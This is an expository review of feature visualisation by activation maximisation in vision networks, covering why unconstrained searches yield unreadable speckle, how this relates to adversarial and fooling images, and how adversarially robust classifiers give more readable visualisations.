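# Feature visualisation by activation maximisation in vision networks: can people read the images, and does learned reconstruction help?

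## What is activation maximisation, and what is it meant to explain?

Activation maximisation is a method for finding out what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. An algorithm searches for the input that makes a chosen part of a trained network, such as a single neuron, respond as strongly as possible. If the network processes images, the result is a synthetic picture called a feature visualisation, which researchers present as showing what the neuron detects. The method dates from 2009 and is still in use; *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) restates the original procedure almost unchanged.

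The basic search tends to return patterns that strongly activate the neuron but in which people recognise nothing. Much of the later research tries to make the images readable, at first by adding simple constraints and more recently by using other networks that have learned to produce realistic images. An image made readable in this way may not explain the original network.

### Image classifiers and their units

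An image classifier is a network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each category in its training data. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a classifier typical of its time. It was trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and its last layer had 1,000 outputs, one per category.

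The network is a series of layers, each of which takes the output of the one before as its input. The first five layers are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a map of numbers that record how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. This map is called a channel, and each number in it is the output of one neuron. The first layer has 64 channels and the next four have 256 each. The two layers after that have 4,096 neurons each, with no spatial arrangement, and are followed by the class outputs. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a Google blog post that made these images widely known, describes the usual progression from edges and corners in the first layer, to shapes such as a door or a leaf in the middle, to whole buildings or trees near the end.

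A unit is the part of the network someone wants to explain, such as a neuron, a channel or a class output. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image $x$. A channel outputs a whole map, so people usually sum or average over it. A unit can also be a direction in a layer, which is a list of weights $v$, one per neuron. The activation of a direction is the weighted sum $\langle \phi(x), v\rangle$ of the layer's outputs $\phi(x)$.

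Directions matter because single neurons are often poor units to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that the photographs that excite a random direction had as much in common as those that excite a single neuron. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that, in their experience, random directions often make sense to people, though less often than single neurons do.

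A more recent way of choosing directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active components out of many. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give the usual form. Leaving out bias terms, the autoencoder turns the layer's output $h$ into a longer list $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and rebuilds $\hat h = W_d z$ from it. Training minimises

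$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry $z_k$ is the activation of one sparse autoencoder feature. The hope is that each feature stands for one thing where a neuron stands for several. Since $z_k$ is a number computed from the image, activation maximisation applies to it as it would to a neuron, and *SALVE* (2025) applies it in just this way, starting from random noise.

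### The search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and its name. Writing $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$, the problem is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x).$$

They added the condition $\|x\| = \rho$, which fixes the overall size of the pixel values. A first-layer unit shows why some such condition is necessary. Before any nonlinearity, the unit computes $a(x) = w\cdot x + b$, which has no maximum if $x$ is unlimited, since doubling any image with $w\cdot x > 0$ increases the activation. With the condition, the maximum is at $x^* = \rho\, w/\|w\|$, a rescaled copy of the unit's own filter. So for the first layer the method only recovers what is already visible in the weights, and it is more useful in deeper layers, where no such formula exists.

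There the search proceeds by gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient $\partial a/\partial x$. This has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the activation changes as that value changes.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\partial a(x_t)/\partial x_t$.
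4. Repeat until the activation stops rising much.

Backpropagation computes the gradient, as it does when a network is trained, but instead of updating the weights, activation maximisation keeps them fixed and changes the image's pixels. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the images in the dataset.

The activation of a deep unit is a non-convex function of the pixels, so gradient ascent guarantees only a local maximum, and different starting images may lead to different results. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit on networks trained on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and on small patches of natural images (12 × 12). To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same picture, even for units in the third layer. This agreement disappeared with 20 × 20 patches, and they suspected that the method had worked before only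 because the images were so simple.

A colour image for a standard ImageNet classifier has over 150,000 pixel values, compared with 144 in those small patches. Even so, different random starts on such classifiers often end in similar images, according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019). This similarity doesn't establish that the images show everything a unit responds to. One unit in the survey responds to both human and lion faces, and a search that kept producing the same picture would show only one of them.

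To their knowledge, Simonyan and colleagues were the first to apply the method to ImageNet classifiers. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty, maximising $S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2$, where $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $I$. They started from an all-zero image and added the average training image to the result.

Their score $S_c$ is the class output before the softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities:

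$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability $P_c$ because the search can raise the probability of "banana" by making the image less like every other class, without adding anything banana-like. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were poor.

There is a rival explanation, which concerns the optimisation. The gradient of the probability is

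$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right).$$

With 1,000 classes and a starting image that resembles none of them, $P_c$ may be around 0.001, and that factor makes the early steps tiny. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this factor, rather than the other classes' scores, is why maximising probabilities works poorly. Maximising $\log P_c$ removes it, and they report good results with the logarithm. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried an equivalent trick and saw no improvement over raw probabilities, though they add that probabilities become workable once a strong image model constrains the search. The cause remains unsettled, and most work uses the scores. One drawback of scores is that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the output for "impala", a similar-looking antelope,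 and sometimes more strongly.

### Dataset examples, and why people wanted something else

An easier way to find images that excite a unit is to run a large collection of real images through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations. These images are called dataset examples. Szegedy and colleagues wrote the procedure as the same arg max, with $x$ restricted to a set of held-out photographs.

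Erhan and colleagues considered this first and saw two difficulties. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and how to work out what they have in common. And perhaps only a portion of each image contributes to the activation, which is hard to determine by inspection. Nguyen and colleagues put the second difficulty concretely: if a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. They add that the collection may simply not contain the most informative images. (Simonyan and colleagues made no such case against photographs. They wanted a single image representative of a class, as the network scores it.)

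The ambiguity between bird and branch does mislead in practice. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model describe sparse autoencoder features from the five photographs that activated each one most. It described one feature as a bird perched amid blossoms. When the researchers instead gave the model a blank image and added the feature directly to its internal activations, it described thin, intertwining branches with berries. They then inspected 300 features in the InternVL3 model. For 125 of them, the description based on photographs named an animal when the feature concerned the background, even though a heatmap on each photograph marked where the feature was active. Blanking out the inactive regions reduced this to 19. These counts are weak evidence of how common the mistake is, because the 300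 were the features on which the two methods differed most, and a language model wrote the descriptions.

Marking the active region doesn't fully solve the problem either, because in vision transformers, a newer type of network, every layer mixes information from across the whole image. Han and colleagues found a feature they labelled "Despair" that was most active on a patch of bare floor, though spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. In one late layer, about 14% of the 100 features they checked by hand had this kind of mismatch.

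A synthetic image seems to avoid the problem, since the search added everything in it to raise the activation. Olah and colleagues say this establishes a causal link, which a photograph cannot do. The best-known example comes from Mordvintsev and colleagues, whose images for the class "dumbbell" kept including a muscular arm. Photographs could not easily have exposed this, because if most pictures of dumbbells also show somebody lifting one, the top-ranked photographs will contain arms whether or not the network uses them. The synthetic images started from noise, so the arms in them are decent evidence that arm-like patterns raise the dumbbell score.

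The causal argument shows that certain patterns can excite the unit, but not that they are what excites it when the network processes ordinary photographs. Dataset examples are better evidence of that. They also cover the whole range from weak to strong activation, while the search gives only one extreme. In practice, people use both. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had a unit whose synthetic image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. Further synthetic images, which they forced to differ from one another, suggested fur texture in general. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with about the colour and texture of dog fur.

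### Readable, activating and faithful

An image can succeed or fail as an explanation in three ways. It is readable if people can name what it depicts. It is activating if it strongly excites the unit. It is faithful if its content matches what the unit responds to in natural images.

Suppose a unit responds to bicycle wheels in photographs, and the search returns a field of coloured speckle that activates it three times as strongly as any photograph does. This image is activating, but it is not readable, because nobody can name anything in it, and it is not faithful, because no photograph that activates the unit looks like it. A sharp picture of a teapot that doesn't activate the unit is readable but neither activating nor faithful. A crisp picture of a cyclist, produced with the help of a model that has learned what photographs look like, is harder to judge. People can read it, and it activates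 the unit because it contains two wheels. But the cyclist is there only because bicycles in photographs usually have riders, so a person who concluded that the unit detects cyclists would be wrong.

Activation, readability and faithfulness also differ in how hard they are to check. Measuring activation takes one pass through the network, while assessing readability requires human judges. Checking faithfulness requires knowing how the unit behaves across natural images, which is what the picture was supposed to reveal.

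Papers use terms differently, which can easily mislead readers. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call a set of images faithful when it activates the unit strongly on average, which is the second criterion above. They measure interpretability by how close the images stay to the distribution of natural images. This is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for readability, because many real photographs show nothing that anyone could name.

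### Adversarial examples and image priors

There are many real examples of speckle like that in the invented case. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that an unconstrained search produced for the output "bell pepper". The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but it looks like noise to a person.

These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network's output changes greatly. Szegedy and colleagues first described them. For a correctly classified image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the network assigns $l$ to $x + r$. They made one ImageNet classifier label a range of ordinary pictures "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stress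 that these are deliberately chosen worst-case changes and that the network gives its wrong answer with high confidence. The procedure is nearly the same as activation maximisation, since both follow gradients to change an image so that a chosen output rises, but the adversarial search starts from a photograph and activation maximisation starts from noise.

The standard response to unreadable results is an image prior, which is any constraint that favours some images over others during the search. In general form the problem becomes

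$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big),$$

where $R(x)$ is large for images that the researcher wants to avoid. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on pixel values is a simple prior. Mordvintsev and colleagues required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs, and reported that searching for "banana" from noise works poorly without this.

A learned prior comes from a model trained on images, such as a generator, which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, or a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. A decoder is a network trained to turn another network's activations back into an image. Learned reconstruction means using a trained generator, diffusion model or decoder to produce the explanatory picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert order the options by how tightly they constrain the search, from no constraint, through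 simple penalties and learned priors, to allowing only images that already exist, which amounts to picking dataset examples.

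## Why does unconstrained search return patterns that people cannot read?

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a search without an image prior can change each one separately. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, but coordinated changes can add up to a large increase in a unit's activation without forming anything a person would recognise.

### Many small changes add up

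The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear unit, $a(x) = w\cdot x + b$. Let it have $n = 150{,}528$ inputs with values between 0 and 1, and let every weight be either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, so that the average weight size is $m = 0.01$. Now change every input by $\epsilon = 1/255$, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. If each change has the same sign as its weight, every product in the sum is positive and the activation rises by

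$$\epsilon m n = \tfrac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9.$$

If the changes have random signs, the typical effect is only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n} \approx 0.015$. The aligned change has $\sqrt{n}\approx 388$ times that effect, though a person could see neither change.

The invisible change also affects the activation more than the visible content of a photograph does. If the signs of the weights have no relation to a particular photograph, whose values typically lie about 0.25 from their average, then everything visible in the photograph moves the activation by about $0.25\times m\sqrt{n}\approx 1$, a sixth of what the invisible change adds.

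Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. The limit on each pixel's change stays the same as images get larger, but the effect on the activation grows in proportion to $n$. Their example was a one-layer model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The most damaging change to the input of such a model follows the signs of the weights exactly, and a change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error rate to 99%. They remarked that a person would not readily connect the pattern with 3s or 7s. Activation maximisation from a blank image, with the same limit on each pixel, would return the same pattern. The picture may therefore be unreadable even for a one-layer model, where the search can find the true maximum.

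Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply, because common components such as ReLU are linear over wide ranges. To test this, they shifted every pixel value by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, this changed the label that GoogLeNet, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

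Their experiments with noise are closer to activation maximisation. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Given 1,000 images of random noise, the network assigned some class a probability above 0.5 in 93.4% of cases, about half of them to "frog" and none to "airplane". They then took a single gradient step from noise towards a chosen class. This succeeded in 75.3% of attempts averaged over the ten classes, and in 24.7% for "airplane", the hardest class. The procedure is activation maximisation stopped after one update, and the result still looks like noise because one step barely changes the image.

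The linear account is too strong, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces joined together, and counted the pieces along straight lines through the input space. A photograph and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, whereas the linear account, taken literally, requires them to lie on the same one. The path between them also crossed significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. I think a weaker form of the argument about accumulation still holds, because the activation can keep rising along a path even if its slope changes many times.

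### Where the fine grain comes from

Accumulation explains how an unreadable pattern can raise the activation so much, but it doesn't determine what the pattern looks like, which in practice is usually fine-grained. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles it completes across the image, so speckle has a high frequency and a gradual fade from dark to light has a low one. *Feature Visualization* describes the results of unconstrained search as dominated by high frequencies. Some of what the neuron detects tends to appear if the search runs for long enough, but adjusting the step size doesn't remove the noise.

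Part of the cause is the way many networks shrink an image as they process it. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time. Along a single row, a filter three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixel 3 contributes to two outputs and pixel 4 to only one. Backpropagation adds up these contributions. If all the weights are equal and every output matters equally, the gradient along the row alternates 2, 1, 2, 1, and in two dimensions it forms a grid of 4s, 2s and 1s. Later strided layers add coarser grids. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group, has a similar effect because it passes the gradient only to that value's position. Gradient ascent then adds these grids to the image at every step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think these grids are an important part of the explanation, though they say they do not fully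 understand why the high-frequency patterns form.

Photographs also contain much less fine detail than an unconstrained search produces. The amplitude of a photograph's components falls roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the frequency, so a component at 100 cycles per image is about a hundredth as strong as one at 1 cycle. The gradient has no such fall-off, so its high-frequency components are large. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* attributes the noise largely to this difference.

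The difference is larger than it may sound because a two-dimensional image has many more high-frequency components than low-frequency ones. If all components up to 112 cycles per image had equal amplitude, those between 56 and 112 cycles would hold three quarters of the total energy (the sum of the squared amplitudes). With $1/f$ amplitudes, they would hold about 15% ($\ln 2/\ln 112$).

Each update to a linear unit's weights is a multiple of the input image, so patterns that hardly occur in the training photographs hardly change the weights. The unit's response to those patterns stays near its random initial value unless a penalty shrinks it. This leftover response has almost no effect when the unit is shown photographs, but an unconstrained search can produce images in which its effect is large.

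### Are adversarial changes really high-frequency?

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) found that the dataset affects which frequencies matter in adversarial changes, although many researchers had assumed that these changes are also high-frequency noise. They measured how strongly a classifier's output depends on each frequency in an adversarial change. The important frequencies were high for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, but low to middling for ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet.

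In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues trained classifiers on images with 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the frequency range removed. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. So the frequencies that attacks exploit seem to depend on which ones the classifier needs. On the larger datasets, people couldn't see the low-frequency changes either. Most of these experiments used ResNet-18, although Maiya and colleagues report similar behaviour in other architectures.

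Some work attributes the pattern to the dataset alone, which is probably too simple. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also finds TinyImageNet classifiers more vulnerable at low frequencies, but in its experiments adversarial changes were also lower in frequency for a model that relied more on low frequencies. By contrast, a survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), cites work in which high frequencies dominated universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many images. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the literature as contradictory and notes that attacking low and high frequencies together can work better.

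None of this contradicts the speckle in unconstrained visualisations, because an adversarial change has to stay small, while activation maximisation can move much further from its starting image. Maiya and colleagues also use the 64 frequencies of an 8 × 8 block of pixels and call roughly the first half low, which includes stripes that repeat about every five pixels. In a 224-pixel image, a person would call that fine texture. "High-frequency" is therefore a fair description of how the images look, but it doesn't identify what makes the network respond to them. On an ImageNet classifier, a prior that removed only the finest detail would still allow many adversarial changes.

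There is less evidence on vision transformers. Standard ones have no pooling between layers, but they cut the image into square patches and apply the same weights to each, which could also imprint a grid. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* visualised ViT-B/16, a standard transformer with 16 × 16 patches. Channels in its first two layers gave periodic dots, lines and stripes, and its class outputs gave more abstract and diffuse images than those of three convolutional networks. But these are descriptions by eye, and the searches used a Fourier method that suppresses fine noise, so the results are weak evidence of what an unconstrained search would return.

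### Fooling images

Searches that use no gradients also end in unreadable images, so gradient grids can't be the whole explanation. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used artificial evolution to produce what they called fooling images. Their program changed images at random and kept any that raised the network's confidence in some class above the previous best.

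"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" used evolutionary search with two ways of representing images. When each pixel could change independently, the results looked like static. A network trained on handwritten digits labelled such images as digits with 99.99% confidence after fewer than 50 generations. On ImageNet, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. In the second representation, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median ImageNet confidence then reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, but the images were regular patterns that people still couldn't identify. Gradient ascent on the class probability also reached 99.99% confidence, with mostly unrecognisable images.

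People could often see how the regular images related to their classes once they knew the class. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object. Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. In a 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write that in gradient ascent on pixels, too, adding another local feature is easier than arranging the whole image coherently.

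Their main hypothesis is that a classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, but not $p(x)$, how likely the image is to occur. The region of image space that it labels "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy, and a search can end up far from any photograph. They suggested that a model which also estimated $p(x)$ might be harder to fool, because it could lower its confidence in unlikely images. Some evidence suggests that generative training alone isn't enough. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one generative model of handwritten digits and found an error rate of 97.5% on adversarial examples, though they didn't rule out that another kind would do better.

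Nguyen and colleagues also retrained networks with the fooling images as an extra class. Fifteen rounds of this didn't help on digits. On ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network had partly learned to recognise the drawing method, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made the same way into the fooling class.

Newer networks can have the same weakness. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) searched for inputs that produce a chosen output in networks trained on handwritten digits. For two vision transformers, they started from random images and used a root-finding algorithm. For small fully connected networks, they inverted one layer at a time, starting from the output. Every image they show scored at least 0.9 for its target digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. The images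 from a one-layer network looked somewhat like digits, but those from deeper networks and the transformers looked random. The fully connected networks have no strides or pooling, which is further evidence that search can return unreadable images without gradient grids.

Some of this randomness comes from the method, though. In the fully connected networks, Pattichis and colleagues added random vectors from each layer's null space, the set of vectors that the layer's weights map to zero. These vectors change the image without changing the layer's output. The results are good evidence that the class score leaves much of the image undetermined, but weaker evidence that the visible noise produces the score. They tested only digits, so the results don't show how easily the methods would work on an ImageNet classifier.

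### Features or bugs?

So far the unreadable patterns have looked like faults in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them are real regularities in photographs that people happen not to see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

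$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but does not meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that a person could not see.

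Their main experiment trains a network on images that look mislabelled. For example, they change a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an existing classifier labels it "cat", then store it with that label. They do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the changes were meaningless quirks of the old classifier, the new network should learn nothing useful from them.

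Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each class to another. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content then consistently predicts the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would misclassify ordinary photographs. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet photographs |
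|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The changes must therefore have carried information about the classes that also holds in unaltered photographs.

One objection is that some of this information may be of the ordinary, visible kind, because making a dog score higher as a cat might add very faint traces of robust cat features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. This weakens the result but does not overturn it. The objection applies less to the fixed-rule version, where faint traces of the new class would have to compete with the plainly visible features of the old one.

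Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial changes without useful features also exist. He trained a target network and ten others on CIFAR-10, then searched for changes that made the target network choose a wrong class but left the other ten correct. These changes fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network reached 2.5% accuracy on correctly labelled photographs, compared with 23.7% for ordinary ones.

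That 23.7% is well below the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained. In Nakkiran's run, the new network scored higher against the shifted labels (40.4%), which suggests that it had mostly learned the visible content. With a different limit on the size of the change, the order reversed, with 33.2% against the unshifted labels and 27.3% against the shifted ones. How much a network learns from the invisible part evidently depends on how the experimenter makes the changes.

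Nakkiran also built a case in which no such features seem to exist. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed at 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results, but replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs would not remove the examples that do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates the two kinds, using "adversarial bugs" only for examples that don't directly use non-robust features.

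A different challenge is that non-robust features may not be real features at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built datasets that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised classifier. They trained networks on these datasets by ordinary classification and by three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then scored how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to training on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts particular to one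 way of training.

This is a reasonable definition of a real feature, but explaining a supervised classifier requires knowing what that classifier uses. If it relies on a shortcut to label photographs, a faithful explanation should include that shortcut, even if a network trained to remove noise would not use it.

An unreadable visualisation could therefore contain predictive patterns, bugs, or both. Testing whether an image gets the same label from another network is a rough way to separate them. This works for class outputs, but hidden neurons generally have no counterparts in other networks. Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on their regular ImageNet images. A second network with the same architecture but different random initial weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of them, but both networks were more than 99% confident in only 6.1%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different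 architectures, about a fifth of the images kept their label. The images seem to combine patterns that many networks respond to with patterns that only the network under study responds to.

If a classifier relies on predictive patterns that people can't see, an image prior that removes them makes the picture more readable but less faithful to the network. Ilyas and colleagues draw this conclusion, and argue that improving the explanation method alone can't produce explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, so the network's training has to change as well.

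## Do adversarially robust networks give readable images?

If an unconstrained search returns speckle, either the search is flawed or the network really does respond to speckle. One way to find out is to run the same search on a network trained to be insensitive to small changes in the image. Several groups have done this since 2019, and the images are much easier to read.

### Adversarial training

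Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to minimise the average loss $\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ of image $x$ a low probability. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

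The inner maximisation is an adversarial attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered photographs. In practice, for each batch of photographs, the algorithm takes a few gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, scaling the change back whenever it exceeds $\varepsilon$. It then updates the weights to make the network label the altered photographs correctly. A network that keeps its accuracy under such attacks is adversarially robust.

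Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained networks with seven attack steps and $\varepsilon = 3$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Here $\varepsilon$ limits $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A change of size 3 spread evenly over 150,528 values alters each by $3/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.008$, about two steps of an 8-bit image. They describe this training as a prior on what the network can learn, namely that a change that doesn't affect people shouldn't affect the network either. The training discourages the use of non-robust features.

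### The same search on a robust network

Engstrom and colleagues trained a robust ResNet-50 and compared it with an ordinary one. They maximised the activation of units in the layer just before the class outputs, using 200 steps of gradient ascent from noise or random photographs, with no regularisation and no real limit on how far the image could change. On the ordinary network, activation rose easily, but the resulting images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. On the robust network, the images contained recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, and a given unit produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images.

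Both networks have the same strides and pooling, so grid patterns in the gradients can't explain the difference. The choice of layer also makes the result more impressive, because Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that neurons in the corresponding layer of GoogLeNet didn't seem to represent anything meaningful, even with regularisation.

There is some evidence that the pictures are faithful too. Engstrom and colleagues report that the concepts in a unit's picture also appear in the test photographs that activate it most. This is a small check, since they illustrate it with two randomly chosen units and judge the match by eye. Most of the pictures in the main text come from Restricted ImageNet, but Engstrom and colleagues report similar results on the full ImageNet.

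For class outputs, the main work is *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). Each search started from a random image drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the class's training photographs, so the image already had roughly the colours and layout of the class. Sixty gradient steps turned this blurry image into a fairly realistic picture. The starting image is itself a weak image prior, so these pictures are less clean evidence about the network than ones that start from noise.

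Santurkar and colleagues also scored the pictures automatically. The Inception Score uses a separate classifier, and is higher when the classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. Their pictures scored 259.0 on ImageNet, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 331.9 for real photographs. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest this is because the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can also fool the classifier behind the Inception Score. A high Inception Score may therefore show only that the pictures strongly activate a second network.

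In one failed attempt at image editing, they trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and tried to turn zebras into horses by raising the "horse" score. This didn't work as they had hoped, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. The failure is still useful for understanding what the classifier had learned.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

A network has perceptually aligned gradients if following the gradient of a class score adds things to the image that people associate with that class. The name comes from Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They wanted to know whether the effect depended on adversarial training in particular, so they tried randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the image:

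$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big].$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary network, trained on noisy photographs in their main experiments, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so at each step of the search they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. The ImageNet images again resembled their target classes but often lacked overall coherence. One for "solar dish", for example, contained several overlapping dishes. The search tended to produce one coherent object with more noise and features scattered across the image with less.

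Smoothing can be seen as a change to either the network or the search. Gradient ascent on a smoothed score is the same calculation as gradient ascent on the original network with fresh noise added to the image at every step, and that noise could be called a regulariser. Adversarially trained networks are the cleaner test because the search there uses no regulariser.

The effect also extends beyond classifiers to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a photograph. In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) trained such networks and used their gradients to fill in missing regions plausibly.

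### How far does the improvement go?

The 2019 results rest largely on the researchers' own inspection of their pictures. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, took a more quantitative approach. They started from noise, raised the logarithm of a class probability by gradient ascent, and stopped once the probability passed 0.9. After collecting many such images for one class, they estimated in how many independent directions the images varied, using

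$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If all the variance lies in one direction, $d=1$, and if it is equal in all directions, $d$ is the number of pixel values.

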